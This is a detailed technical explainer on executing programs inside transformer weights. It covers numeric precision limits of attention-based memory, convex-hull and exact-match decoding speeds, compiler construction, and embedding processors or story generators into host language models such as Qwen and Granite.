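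The tie-breaking offset is much harder to carry over to softmax. Suppose a run has a million tokens and the program writes to the same cell twice, ten tokens apart. With the offset t/T, the two scores differ by only 0.00001. To reduce the older record to a thousandth of the newer one's weight, β has to be about 700,000, and a factor of 9,999 would leave the two almost equal. Brösamle and Eckstein raise the same objection to earlier proofs about Turing machines. Scaling can in principle turn any hard-max transformer into a softmax transformer, but the weights have to become unrealistically large if the gaps between scores shrink as the sequence grows.

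The code in the post may be a "completely standard" transformer, as Tzamos puts it, but with ordinary softmax it would behave like the machine he describes only if its weights contained very large numbers. Percepta's fast decoder uses hard-max, searching for the single best key. Tzamos says he doesn't know whether exact softmax could be made equally efficient.

### How large an address can be

The correct address scores only 1 higher than its neighbours, however large the address is, but the scores grow as the square of the address. Computers store these scores as floats, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits, so for large enough addresses, rounding erases the difference of 1.

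A float with p significant bits can represent every whole number up to 2^p. For addresses from 0 up to some limit, the largest odd numbers in the calculation are the squares. The term 2ij can be twice as large, but it is always even, so it needs no extra bit. The lookup is therefore guaranteed to be exact as long as every address i satisfies i² ≤ 2^p, or i ≤ 2^(p/2).

| Format | Significant bits | Every whole number exact up to | Addresses exact up to |
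|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 256 | 16 |
| 32-bit float | 24 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |
| 64-bit float | 53 | about 9.0 × 10¹⁵ | about 95 million |

In 32-bit floats, the method fails at the next address, i = 4,097. The correct score there is 16,785,409, and both neighbours should score 16,785,408. Beyond 2^24, 32-bit floats can represent only even numbers, so if the hardware rounds after each operation, all three scores come out as 16,785,408 and the head returns the average of three cells. Multiplying all the scores by a large factor doesn't help, because the rounding errors grow by the same factor. Hardware that rounds only once, after multiplying and adding, gets this case right, so the method is guaranteed only up to the bound but still works at some higher addresses.

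The smallest amount of memory a WebAssembly program can request is one page of 65,536 bytes, far more than 4,096 addresses can cover. A program that used the full 32-bit address range would exceed even the 64-bit bound.

The replications provide little evidence to compare with these bounds. The austegard.com post reports "exact memory addressing" and times lookups over 50,000 entries, but it doesn't state the number format or test where the addressing fails. At address 50,000, the score is 2.5 billion, where neighbouring 32-bit floats are 256 apart, so cells 10 places away could tie with the right one. The test therefore either used 64-bit floats or timed lookups that 32-bit arithmetic couldn't guarantee to be correct. *WASM Interpreter Transformer* has 32-bit weights and passes all 50 of its test programs, but short programs only use addresses well below 4,096.

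The tie-breaking offset also uses precision. For a run of up to 2^23 tokens (about 8.4 million, enough for Percepta's hard Sudoku), the offset t/T needs 23 binary digits after the point. A 64-bit float then has 30 binary digits left for i², which reduces the limit from 95 million to about 32,768. A 32-bit float has one left, so the method is unusable with this offset for a trace of that length. Tzamos doesn't state which format Percepta's decoder uses. PyTorch uses 32 bits by default.

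Running sums tolerate rounding better because the precision they need depends on the size of the sum, and stack depths are small. But in bfloat16, once a sum exceeds about 256, rounding the average can shift the recovered sum by a whole unit, and an instruction pointer that is off by one fetches the wrong instruction.

Other kinds of key avoid large numbers but give up something else. Yang and colleagues compare several ways to look up one of N positions, and Brösamle's binary keys can be set beside them:

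| Key | Coordinates | Lead of the correct key | Largest numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 2 | 1 | about N² |
| One coordinate per address | N | 1 | 1 |
| Layer-norm hash | 4 | shrinks as N grows | bounded |
| Binary digits as +1 and −1 | about log₂ N | 2 | about log₂ N |

The layer-norm hash rescales each address to a vector of fixed length, which keeps its numbers small but makes neighbouring addresses increasingly hard to tell apart. Binary keys are the most robust. With Brösamle's 64 coordinates, an exact match scores 64 and any other key scores at most 62, and even bfloat16 can distinguish those scores. Brösamle and Eckstein also encode positions in binary. They calculate that their construction tolerates bfloat16 rounding up to contexts of around 10^38 tokens, whereas rounding can break earlier constructions at short lengths even with 32 bits. Percepta accepts the parabola's large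 numbers because its fast search needs keys with two coordinates.

### Arithmetic in the feed-forward layers

Once the operands are in the residual stream, a feed-forward layer has to compute with them. Its basic unit is the function relu(a), which returns a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such units are enough to test whether a whole number z has reached a threshold θ. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, give the identity, which comes from a compiler called QwenPU:

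[z ≥ θ] = relu(z − θ + 1) − relu(z − θ)

The left side is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. When z is at or above the threshold, the two terms on the right differ by 1. When z is below it, z − θ + 1 is at most 0, so both terms are 0.

This is enough to add two bytes. If the bytes are a and b and the carry from the previous byte is c, their sum z = a + b + c is between 0 and 511. The new carry is 1 if z ≥ 256 and 0 otherwise, and the result byte is z − 256 × carry. For 200 + 100, z is 300. The two units give relu(45) − relu(44) = 1, so the carry is 1 and the result byte is 44. The next two bytes are both 0, so their sum with the carry is 1. The machine emits `2c 01 00 00` in hexadecimal, lowest byte first, which is 44 + 256 = 300.

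The carry never appears among these tokens. A machine that emits one byte per pass must either recompute the carry for the next byte or leave it in the KV cache, where an attention head can read it. A reader of the trace can reconstruct the carry from the operands.

Number formats also restrict this arithmetic. In bfloat16, 200 + 101 = 301 would be stored as 300, making the low byte wrong by 1. Chawla and Dhiman therefore require the highest and lowest values of z to differ by at most 511, so that one of two mirrored versions of the identity keeps every intermediate number within 256. The sum of two bytes and a carry ranges from 0 to 511, so the carry test is just within the limit, provided the network never stores z itself.

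The layer also has to perform the right operation. In *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, each neuron's gate reads a flag for one instruction, and if a different instruction is active, the gate and the neuron's output are both 0. The build covers 17 operations with 52 neurons. Comparing a and b uses the threshold identity with z = a − b and θ = 1. For multiplication, one operand serves as the gate and the other as the value, so the neuron outputs their product. This works only if the operand in the gate isn't negative, and a second neuron with both signs reversed would cover negative operands. A single layer without gates can't multiply two variable numbers exactly. Yang and colleagues give an approximation whose error can grow with the cube of the operands' size.

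Bitwise operations such as AND work on the separate binary digits of a number, and the same build uses eight heads to fetch them. For single digits a and b, AND is relu(a + b − 1). A feed-forward layer could also look up any function of m binary digits in a table, but this takes up to 2^m neurons, or 65,536 for two whole bytes.

### From a number to a token

The network now has to turn its result R into a token. *WASM Interpreter Transformer* uses the parabola again. The token for byte value v gets the score 2vR − v², which is highest when v = R, so greedy decoding picks the token for R.

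This last step also rounds the value. If softmax leakage has turned an 8 into 8.02, the token for 8 still scores highest, so the next lookup retrieves exactly 8. As long as errors stay below one half, they don't build up from one token to the next.

Within a pass, though, the arithmetic can magnify an error before rounding. The threshold identity is exact only for whole numbers. Between θ − 1 and θ it rises gradually from 0 to 1, and Yang and colleagues warn that constructions of this kind must avoid inputs in that gap. If the bytes should add up to 255 but the attention heads return 255.02, an error of the size calculated above for β = 10, the carry is 0.02 instead of 0. The layer subtracts 256 times this carry, or 5.12, leaving 249.9. The machine then emits a token for 250, so even accurate reads of that address will later return 250 instead of 255.

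## What each step costs, and how fast programs run

To produce token t, an attention head scores about t keys in the KV cache. A run of T tokens therefore takes about T²/2 scores per head, or 5 × 10¹¹ for a million tokens. A search that needed only log₂(T) operations per token would take about 2 × 10⁷ operations for the same run, because log₂ of a million is roughly 20.

Percepta's network has seven layers of 18 heads, or 126 in total. For a Sudoku run of 5.4 million tokens, the upper estimate from earlier, these heads would have to compute about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ scores. A processor computing 100 billion scores a second would need five hours.

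In a network this small, the lookups soon take more computation than everything else. The weight matrices in the seven layers contain about 64,000 numbers, so each token takes about 64,000 multiplications, not counting the lookups and the output layer. Scoring a key with two coordinates takes two multiplications, so the 126 heads together need that many after about 250 tokens. At token one million, they would need about 4,000 times as many.

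Larger models also slow down, but later. Brösamle timed an ordinary softmax transformer with 0.8 billion parameters on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. It took 2.7 milliseconds per token at the start and 35.9 after about 150,000 tokens, when the KV cache had filled the card's memory.

### Searching the convex hull

Tzamos replaces the scan with a geometric search for the key that lies furthest in the query's direction. If the keys were nails in a board, a rubber band stretched around them would trace their convex hull, with corners at the nails where it bends. Whatever the query's direction, a ruler held at right angles to it and slid in from far away would touch a corner, or two at once if there is a tie, before reaching any nail inside the band.

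Suppose the keys are (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 3), (1, 3) and (2, 1). The first four are the corners of the convex hull, and (2, 1) lies inside it. The query (1, 1) gives the keys scores of 0, 4, 7, 4 and 3, so it selects (4, 3). The query (−1, 2) gives scores of 0, −4, 2, 5 and 0, so it selects (1, 3). No query selects (2, 1), and adding keys won't change that, because new keys can only enlarge the hull. With hard-max attention, the software can therefore delete this key.

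A memory read can find the highest-scoring corner without scoring every corner. Memory reads use only the upper side of the hull, where the score rises to a single peak and then falls. Comparing two neighbouring corners near the middle therefore rules out about half of the candidates. Suppose memory has one record for each address from 1 to 8, and the machine reads address 3. With the parabolic keys from the previous section, the scores are 5, 8, 9, 8, 5, 0, −7 and −16. Address 4 scores higher than address 5, so the peak is at 4 or below. Address 3 scores higher than address 2, which leaves 3 and 4, and a third comparison picks 3. Eight corners take three comparisons, and a million take about 20.

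The software also has to add each new key to the hull. If the key falls inside, the software can ignore it. Otherwise the key becomes a corner, and the software removes any old corners that the new hull encloses. Each key can be removed only once, so with a balanced search tree an insertion also takes logarithmic time on average. Running sums take even less work because all keys in a sum head are identical. The hull is a single point, and the software only needs to store the total of the values and how many there are.

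On the parabola every address is a corner, so the hull alone removes none of them. The austegard.com post therefore calls the convex-hull description "slightly misleading" and attributes the gain to the single peak in the scores. That is right for a memory with one record per address, but the hull can also save space when a program keeps overwriting a cell. With the small time offset described earlier, the new record lies directly above the old one, so the old one drops off the upper hull. A loop counter with a million records would leave a single corner, and the lookup structure would grow with the number of cells in use rather than the length of the run. Tzamos doesn't explain how Percepta's software breaks ties, which determines whether it saves this space.

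In the same rebuild, the search was 35 times as fast as a full scan at 50,000 entries. The post's figure of 100 to 200 times at a million entries is an extrapolation. Based on operation counts alone, the search would be about 3,200 times as fast at 50,000 entries. The measured gain is probably so much smaller because a scan is one uninterrupted pass over an array, which processors do very efficiently, while a search jumps from place to place, with a fixed overhead for each jump. Operation counts show how the work grows with length, but they are a poor guide to the speed-up at any given length.

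### What the fast search requires

The method needs heads with two-dimensional keys. Tzamos says it extends to three dimensions but quickly becomes less efficient beyond that. The language models Brösamle tested have 64 dimensions per head, and he knows of no comparably efficient exact method for the general problem of finding the highest-scoring key in that many dimensions. The search therefore can't speed up an existing language model with wide heads, so someone would have to train a new one with many narrow heads. Tzamos says such networks train efficiently and can capture complicated logic, but he gives no results for a language model.

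The head must also read only one key, or a few. Exact softmax needs the score of every key, so the search can't skip any. As a compromise, Tzamos suggests finding the k best keys and applying softmax to those alone. The software would keep the hull of all the points, the hull of the points left inside it, and so on. He estimates that this would take O(k + log n) time for n keys, but reports no test. This is an option for language, where mixing several values is often useful. In a memory read, the next-best keys belong to old records of the same cell or to records of its neighbours, so mixing in their values would bring back the leakage described in the previous section.

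The search doesn't speed up the rest of the forward pass. The model still multiplies by all its weights for every token and produces tokens one at a time. In a large model, the weights determine the speed. Brösamle's softmax model with 8 billion parameters takes 22.8 milliseconds per token at the start of a run, when there is almost nothing to look up. At five tokens per instruction, that is about nine instructions a second, so a million instructions would take more than a day. An executor that uses the decoding loop therefore has to be small, or the larger model around it has to skip most of its weights while a program runs.

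### A dictionary instead of a search

Brösamle's exact-match attention removes the search. The network reduces each coordinate of a query or key to its sign, so 64 coordinates become a 64-bit number. A head then returns the value of the latest earlier token whose key equals the query in every bit, or zeros if no key matches.

Software can implement this rule with a dictionary, a data structure that finds an entry directly from its key. For each token, a head does one lookup and one insertion, and the insertion overwrites any older value with the same key. Neither operation takes longer as the context grows, at least until the dictionary is nearly full.

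His Theorem 2 states that for every such transformer with N parameters, a word-RAM can generate the same output in O(N) steps per token, regardless of context length. The proof stores each head's cache as a trie, a tree that branches on one bit of the key at a time. Finding a 64-bit key takes at most 64 branches, however many keys the tree holds, and this takes less time than multiplying by the weights. Memory use grows with the number of distinct keys.

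His transformers can in turn simulate word-RAMs, so the two theorems can be combined. A program of |P| instructions that runs for t steps on w-bit words can be turned into a transformer that executes it, and another word-RAM can then simulate that transformer. The round trip takes O((t + |x| + |y|) × |P| × poly(w)) steps, where |x| and |y| are the lengths of the input and output and poly(w) is a fixed power of the word size. The slowdown grows with the length of the program but not with the length of the run. His transformer has a neuron for every instruction and computes all of them in every pass, although only one instruction is active, whereas a real processor fetches just the instruction it needs. Percepta's machine avoids the factor |P| because it reads the program from its prompt, but it too computes its whole network for every token.

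To measure generation speed, Brösamle put the dictionaries in a 50-gigabyte table in the computer's main memory and left only the weights on the graphics card. The results table gives the time per token.

| Parameters | Softmax, at the start | Softmax, card's memory full | Exact match, at the start | Exact match, table 80% full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 2.7 ms | 35.9 ms (150,497 tokens) | 3.0 ms | 3.2 ms (481,152 tokens) |
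| 3 billion | 10.5 ms | 34.8 ms (48,913 tokens) | 10.6 ms | 11.0 ms (206,304 tokens) |
| 8 billion | 22.8 ms | 33.3 ms (13,905 tokens) | 22.5 ms | 23.0 ms (135,408 tokens) |

These models are untrained, and the exact-match ones use random keys, which fill the table as fast as possible. A trained model with 834 million parameters filled only 6% of the table after 573,000 tokens and still took 3.1 milliseconds per token. The comparison puts softmax at a disadvantage, though, because most current models let several heads share one set of keys and values. With groups of eight heads, the same card could hold 1.2 million tokens for the smallest model, and the time per token would rise more slowly.

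Speed is useful only if a network can learn to use such a rigid rule. The sign function has no slope that gradient descent can use, so Brösamle substitutes the slope of a smooth function during training. He also starts with a soft form of matching and gradually hardens it. Training this way still takes time quadratic in the length of the text.

In a small memory task, a network using the method reads a list of token pairs and then has to name the partner of each token it sees again. After training on lists of eight pairs, it was almost perfect on lists of 4,096. Gated DeltaNet, an architecture that compresses the whole context into a fixed-size state, failed once the lists got too long.

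The restriction makes models worse at predicting ordinary text. Brösamle trained language models with 29 to 834 million parameters, and from 77 million upwards, each predicted text only as well as a softmax model with 55 to 57% as many parameters. In an easy retrieval test, the largest model found a seven-digit number in 64,000 tokens of filler in 89% of attempts, against 10% for Gated DeltaNet. The test is easy because the filler repeats the same few sentences, and the model's dictionaries stop changing after 21 repetitions. A better test uses rare phrases that recur 8,000 to 16,000 tokens later in real documents. The earlier occurrence improved the exact-match model's predictions by 2.1 nats (a logarithmic measure of prediction error), compared with 0.7 for Gated DeltaNet. Softmax remained clearly ahead of both.

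The training method seems to be part of the problem. About a tenth of the heads in the largest model never find a match. When Brösamle trained the 77-million-parameter model on five times as much text, it became better at predicting text in general but worse at recalling rare phrases at every distance.

### Percepta's speed and an ordinary interpreter's

Tzamos reports 30,000 tokens a second on an unnamed processor. Each instruction takes at most five tokens, so the machine executes at least 6,000 WebAssembly instructions a second. At this rate, a million tokens take 33 seconds and a million five-token instructions take nearly three minutes, which is slower than the "millions of steps in seconds" he promises in his summary. These times fit the Sudoku run, which would come to at most about 1.1 million instructions at five tokens each.

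At 6,000 instructions a second, each instruction takes as long as half a million cycles of a three-gigahertz processor. Much of that time is due to the size of the network, since five passes through 64,000 weights take about 320,000 multiplications. A native addition takes about one cycle. Even if each WebAssembly instruction took ten cycles natively, the processor could run the Sudoku solver's 1.1 million instructions in about four milliseconds.

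*Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (2026) times complete calls to a WebAssembly runtime embedded in an AI agent system. Each call includes starting the module, converting the data to and from text, and running a short program. The median call takes between 256 and 398 microseconds if the system caches compiled modules, and about 5.5 milliseconds if it compiles them every time. Percepta's machine produces 8 to 12 tokens, about two instructions, in the time a cached call takes. Its trace for 3 + 5 has at least 17 tokens and would take over half a millisecond. The two sets of figures come from different computers, but a twofold or threefold difference in processor speed would matter only for very short programs.

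The 30,000 tokens a second is Percepta's own figure. The austegard.com rebuild produced the same traces as a reference interpreter on every test program, but the post gives timings only for the lookups. Brösamle's timings are independent of Percepta but are for a different kind of attention in much larger networks.

Tzamos also argues from the Sudoku run that the real bottleneck for language models on hard puzzles is the computation that very long traces require. A common explanation for their failures is that they commit to each token and can't revise early mistakes, but his machine also produces one token at a time. The run does refute the strong version of that explanation, because a solver can record a guess, find a contradiction and record that it takes the guess back. But programmers supplied the procedure for doing so. A trained model with equally fast attention would still have to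 learn when to backtrack, and do it without errors for millions of tokens.

### Why not just call an interpreter?

Readers of the post soon objected that there is little point in having a neural network imitate an interpreter, since an outside one is faster and uses less compute. The day after publication, the user u1hcw9nx started a Hacker News thread, *Executing programs inside transformers with exponentially faster inference* (2026). One commenter there admired the work but said computation is easy to hand off to a tool and arguably more predictable that way. The figures above leave little doubt that an outside interpreter is faster.

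Tzamos stresses that his machine needs "no external round-trip", but measurements for the embedded runtime show that this trip can be very short. It is slow when the harness has to send a new request to a remote model after each tool call. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* puts a typical language-model request at about 800 milliseconds. In that time Percepta's machine could emit 24,000 tokens, or at least 4,800 instructions, so in-model execution could be faster for programs shorter than that. But most of the delay comes from how the model is hosted, and a provider could also avoid it by running the interpreter next to the model. Percepta's system would also need a handover if the model that writes the program and the executor are separate networks.

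Tzamos also suggests that weights could become a way to distribute software, so that people would deploy one artefact instead of a model plus an interpreter, but he gives no measurements. For now, running C code on his machine at the advertised speed requires the weights, a decoder with the hull search, and a compiler from C to WebAssembly. The decoder, much like an interpreter, is an outside program that someone has to install and maintain.

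The austegard.com post says compiled weights are probably useful, compared with calling a WebAssembly runtime, if someone wants to train through the computation, adjusting a larger model according to how its output would change the program's result. An ordinary interpreter provides no gradients for this. Hard-max attention is also a poor source of them, because a small change to a query usually leaves the same key with the highest score, so the retrieved value doesn't change. Brösamle had to replace his matching rule with a soft one during training for much the same reason. The rebuild included separate attempts to train an executor, but none of them trained a larger model through a compiled one.

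The Hacker News commenter was more interested in the decoding method than in the computer, and imagined a language model that could switch to a kind of attention that needs less computation for long, well-defined stretches of work. Tzamos has similar uses in mind, including one in which a model with two-dimensional heads quickly proposes tokens and an ordinary model checks them and accepts the good ones. This reply has the most measurements behind it, although they don't come from a language model with two-dimensional heads. The rebuild's 35-fold speedup is for isolated lookups. Brösamle's exact-match models are faster over complete forward passes. At 150,000 tokens, the smallest generates text about 11 times as fast as the softmax model of the same shape. However, his trained models predict text only about as well as softmax models little more than half their size.

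## Compiling an interpreter into a model's weights

A compiler for transformers calculates a network's weights from a description of a computation, so every non-zero weight has a known purpose.

### A small program as weights

Suppose a program follows a pointer. It receives an address x, reads the byte u from cell x, reads a second byte v from cell u, and outputs the low byte of u + v. The compiler first writes this as a graph, with a node for each result and arrows to that node from the results it depends on. Here u depends on x, v depends on u, and a carry c depends on both u and v. The output is u + v − 256c.

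Reading a cell means fetching a value from another token, so the compiler assigns each read to an attention head. The carry depends only on numbers already available at the current token, so a feed-forward layer can compute it. Sums with fixed coefficients need no node of their own, because the next weight matrix can compute them.

The compiler then schedules the graph over the layers. The query for v contains u, so the two reads can't share a layer. The first layer's attention reads u, and the second layer's attention reads v. The second feed-forward layer then computes the carry.

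Each result also needs a coordinate in the residual stream, here called a slot, where later layers can find it. Once the network has read u, it no longer needs x, so v can take over the slot. But layers can only add to the residual stream, so a neuron first has to erase x by adding −x. With x = 4, a 7 in cell 4 and a 250 in cell 7, the slots change as follows:

| Part of the network | What it adds | Slot A | Slot B | Slot C |
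|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | x | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, attention | contents of cell A, to slot B | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Layer 1, feed-forward | −A, to slot A | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Layer 2, attention | contents of cell B, to slot A | 250 | 7 | 0 |
| Layer 2, feed-forward | carry of A + B, to slot C | 250 | 7 | 1 |

The output layer computes A + B − 256C = 1 and gives the token for 1 the highest score.

The feed-forward neuron that erases x reads slot A with weight 1 and writes to it with weight −1. Two other neurons compute the carry, and both read slots A and B with weight 1. The first adds a constant of −255 and writes to slot C with weight 1. The second adds −256 and writes to slot C with weight −1. For a sum of 257 they contribute 2 and −1, so the carry is 1. All other feed-forward weights are zero.

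Tracr followed the same outline in 2023. It turns a RASP program into a graph, gives the variables their own coordinates and distributes the operations over layers. It was built to give interpretability researchers networks whose inner workings they already knew. As Sah points out, Tracr leaves out the normalisation steps that real language models use, which cause much of the difficulty of adding a circuit to an existing model.

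### Percepta's compiler

In Tzamos's network, a whole WebAssembly interpreter has to fit into seven layers and 36 coordinates (two for each of the 18 heads in a layer), so reusing slots matters far more than in the example above.

*mlx-transformer-vm*, a third-party port of Percepta's code to the machine-learning library MLX, lists the original's files next to its own, which shows how the compiler works. One file defines a small language for writing computation graphs, and another uses it to describe the WebAssembly machine. A scheduler then arranges the graph by mixed-integer linear programming, a method for optimisation problems in which some unknowns, such as a layer's number, must be whole numbers. A further file calculates the weights analytically. At least in the released code, then, an algorithm computes the interpreter's weights without training, which largely settles the question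 that Tzamos's wording left open.

Percepta released this code, transformer-vm, under the Apache 2.0 licence and updated it on 25 March 2026. It also published a follow-up post, "Constructing an LLM-Computer", after 11 March, when its blog index did not yet list the post. PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *Percepta Research builds LLM-Computer by converting programs to transformer weights*, describes the work as turning traditional programs into weights, which agrees with the repository but adds no detail about the method.

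To check the result, the repository also includes an evaluator that computes the graph exactly without building a transformer, and a conventional WebAssembly interpreter as a reference. Comparing their outputs can show whether a fault lies in the graph or appears only after the graph is converted to weights. The port's documentation names four example programs: hello, addition, Collatz and Fibonacci. Its tests compare the port with the original, so they would miss any mistake the two share. Version 0.1.0 also lacks the scheduler and the weight construction, so it can't be used to confirm that the compiled transformer works.

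### The program in the prompt or in the weights

Because Percepta's machine reads its program from the prompt, one set of weights can run any program that fits.

The alternative is to compile one program into the weights. Percepta's repository has a "specialize" command alongside "build", "compile" and "run" which, judging by its name, does this. Compiler writers call the technique partial evaluation. To run the instruction "subtract 1 from cell 7" in the earlier countdown program, an interpreter has to fetch it, identify it as a subtraction and look up which cell it applies to, every time round the loop. A specialised network already has this information in its weights, so when the instruction pointer is 1, it reads cell 7 and subtracts 1.

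This saves lookups and prompt tokens, but changing the program means compiling new weights. The network may also grow with the program, as it does in Brösamle's construction. A weight matrix is also much harder to read than a prompt, and anyone who receives a specialised network has to check that it contains the program they expected.

### Loom: 22 instructions in eight layers

Loom, which Turkcan published in April 2026, also has an interpreter in its weights, but it reads the program from its state table. It extends Giannou and colleagues' looped machine, which needed ten layers to run a single instruction, SUBLEQ. SUBLEQ subtracts one cell from another and jumps if the result isn't positive. It is enough for any computation, but programs that use only SUBLEQ are long.

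Turkcan fits 22 instructions into eight layers by having all of them share one subtraction circuit. Earlier layers choose the operands so that subtracting them gives the right answer. Copying a value becomes subtracting 0 from it, and 3 + 5 becomes 3 − (−5). If one memory cell contains 3 and another contains 5, the addition takes a single pass:

1. An attention head finds the instruction that the program counter points to and copies it to a scratch area of the table.
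2. Three heads read the cells that the instruction names. The feed-forward layer recognises an addition and prepares 3 and −5.
3. Two heads are available for instructions that follow pointers. The feed-forward layer rounds the prepared operands to exact binary values.
4. The subtraction circuit computes 3 − (−5) = 8.
5. A head writes the 8 to memory, over the 3.
6. The feed-forward layer works out whether the instruction calls for a jump and adds 1 to the program counter.
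7. Since there is no jump, the next layer keeps the increased counter.
8. The last layer rounds memory and the counter to exactly +1 or −1 in every binary digit.

Percepta's machine needs no separate rounding step because picking a token already rounds the result. Loom emits no tokens between instructions, so it relies on layer 8 to keep small attention errors from carrying over from one instruction to the next.

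The choice of instructions affects the size of the network. Loom's STORE instruction writes to an address that the program has calculated. Without it, the compiler needs a separate branch for every array element the program might write to. STORE shortens Turkcan's Sudoku solver from 1,085 instructions to 284, which lets it run on a model file of 7.4 megabytes instead of 29. The instruction needs no extra layer because it only changes the address at which layer 5 writes.

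The default machine has 4.7 million weights, of which only about 8,000 are non-zero. It uses 8-bit integers, from −128 to 127, and has room for 928 instructions and 64 data cells. Each pass takes about 10 milliseconds on an RTX 4080 graphics card, however long the program has been running. At that speed, a move in Turkcan's Snake game, with its 84 instructions, takes most of a second, and one update of his raycasting game takes about five seconds. For interactive use, he supplies an ordinary interpreter that bypasses the transformer.

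He also checks the transformer against this interpreter. The two agree on every program tested, and the transformer passes all 111 tests, including 50 compiled C programs that run for up to 1,000 steps. The subtraction circuit gives the right answer for all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. These tests cover only valid programs. Loom's FIND instruction, for example, searches memory for a value and returns its address. If the value occurs twice, FIND returns an average of the two addresses, and the compiler doesn't check for duplicates.

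### Fitting a circuit into a pretrained model

Percepta's and Turkcan's networks only execute programs, but a host model already uses its whole residual stream for language. A compiler therefore has to add coordinates, layers or both without disturbing the model's existing computation.

Normalisation is the main obstacle. Most current language models divide a token's vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared coordinate) before each attention or feed-forward layer. Sah widens IBM's Granite 4.2 3B from 2,560 to 3,700 coordinates. Even if the 1,140 new coordinates are all zero, they lower the average, so the division leaves every original coordinate 20% larger than before. His compiler therefore multiplies Granite's normalisation weights by √(2,560/3,700), or about 0.83. Without this correction, Granite's accuracy on a set of school science questions fell from 76.7%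 to 57.5%. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, which needs more added coordinates, fell from 92.7% to 38.5%.

Normalisation also rescales the circuit's own numbers, by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold between tokens and layers. Sah therefore gives the circuit an extra coordinate that always starts at 1. If normalisation turns a 7 into 0.7, it turns the 1 into 0.1, and dividing the first by the second recovers the 7. A gated feed-forward layer has no division operation, so a bank of neurons with exponentially spaced weights approximates the division.

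The host model must also be able to use the circuit's answer. Granite normally represents numbers in chunks of up to three digits, but Sah's first circuit emitted one digit per token. With this circuit, Granite's accuracy on 60 school maths problems fell from 68% to 37%. In 18 of the 19 newly wrong answers, the circuit calculated correctly but Granite misread the unfamiliar digit tokens, sometimes as decimals, which a test of the circuit alone would not have shown. Once the circuit emitted the usual chunks, accuracy rose to at least 70%.

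### Running a language model on a processor made of weights

Qwenputer, by the developer Divyansh Agrawal, goes beyond arithmetic by putting a 32-bit RISC-V processor into layers added to Qwen3.5-4B. RISC-V is an open instruction set also used in physical chips. Agrawal's QwenPU adds a vector unit, which applies one instruction to several numbers at once. Its main demonstration is running another language model, stories260K, as a C program. stories260K has 260,000 weights and writes children's stories.

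Each token the host generates advances the processor a little, and most of these tokens don't correspond to any text in the story. According to Chawla and Dhiman, QwenPU needs about 53,000 host tokens to produce one stories260K token. A stories260K token averages 2.11 characters, so each character takes about 25,000 host tokens, and a 300-character story would take about 7.5 million.

*LM²*, published in November 2026, leaves out the processor and compiles the inner model directly into the host, so one pass through the host produces one character. A reader therefore sees no steps between characters, whereas a processor works through the inner model instruction by instruction.

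An ordinary trained network would be hard to compile this way, because its sums would exceed the range of whole numbers that the host's bfloat16 format represents exactly. Chawla and Dhiman therefore trained a story generator in which each hidden neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The first hidden layer uses whole-number weights between −7 and 7, and the later ones use only −1, 0 and 1, with at most 500 non-zero weights per neuron. These limits keep the range of every sum small enough for the two-neuron threshold circuit to be exact, and each hidden layer of the generator fits into one feed-forward layer of the host.

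The generator reads the last 16 characters and eight memory tables. Each table records which character followed a given short context the last time it appeared, so a name from the beginning of a story can influence later text. The host's Gated DeltaNet layers store these tables in a fixed-size state, where new entries overwrite old ones. The network then compares the scores of all 64 possible characters in pairs and selects the highest-scoring one. Always taking the highest score made the text repetitive, with 64% of 16-character stretches repeating an earlier one. The compiled circuit therefore adds a fixed table of pseudo-random numbers to the scores, which reduced the repeated share to 4%.

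Chawla and Dhiman built two versions, which they compare with QwenPU:

| | QwenPU | LM², 0.8-billion host | LM², 4-billion host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host tokens per character | about 25,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Checkpoint (file of weights) | 26.7 GB | 18.1 GB | about 56 GB |
| Bits per character, lower is better | 0.894 | 1.145 | 1.132 |
| 300 characters match the integer reference | not given | yes | yes |
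| Mean KL divergence from the original host | not given | 0.000665 | 0.00069 |
| Host continuations unchanged | not given | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Correct routing, 60 messages | not given | 93% | 100% |

Each token in LM² covers about 1.26 million weight operations of the inner model, compared with roughly six in QwenPU, so the 25,000-fold difference in tokens is not a 25,000-fold speed-up. The two systems also run different inner models, and Chawla and Dhiman don't compare the systems' speeds.

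Bits per character measures how well the generator predicts 2,000 unseen stories. The gap of 0.251 bits between the 0.8-billion version and stories260K means that LM²'s generator gives the correct next character about 16% less probability on average, even though it has 5.7 million non-zero weights, about 22 times as many as stories260K has in total. The restrictions that make the network easy to compile evidently made its predictions considerably worse, although the experiments don't show which restriction had the largest effect. The comparison slightly favours QwenPU, because the 0.894 comes from the original 32-bit stories260K and QwenPU runs a version with weights rounded to 4 bits.

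LM²'s checkpoint is smaller because its host is smaller. With the same 4-billion-parameter host, LM² takes up about twice as much space as QwenPU. The version with a 0.8-billion-parameter host places 40 compiled layers before the host's 24 and widens the residual stream from 1,024 coordinates to 5,632. The host's layers have to be padded to the new width, so a model that would take up about 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes per weight grows to 18.1 gigabytes.

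The integer reference is a conventional program that performs the same whole-number calculations as the trained generator. The merged model reproduced the reference's output for 300 characters of text, both on its own and after a conversation. This match is good evidence that the compiler preserved the generator, at least for runs of this length. It does not measure the quality of the stories, which fail to keep their characters consistent beyond a few sentences.

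The host model's predictions also change slightly. The KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of predicted probabilities differ, is very small in both versions. But even a tiny difference can change a close choice between two tokens, and every later token can then change too. In the larger version, 5 of 16 continuations, each 32 tokens long, differed from the original model's. Users would still have to test the merged model separately.

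### What decides when the circuit runs

In LM², the compiled generator replaces the outside tool, but much of the harness remains, including a routing program outside the weights that controls when the generator starts. The program prompts the host with the question of whether a message requests a story, then compares the host's scores for "yes" and "no". If "yes" scores higher, the program directs the host to open a tool call and write the first sentence, and the generator continues from there.

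The routing program can also skip the host's original layers while the circuit is writing. This raises the speed to 85–90 characters a second on an NVIDIA L4 graphics card, compared with about 7 for an earlier build that ran every layer.

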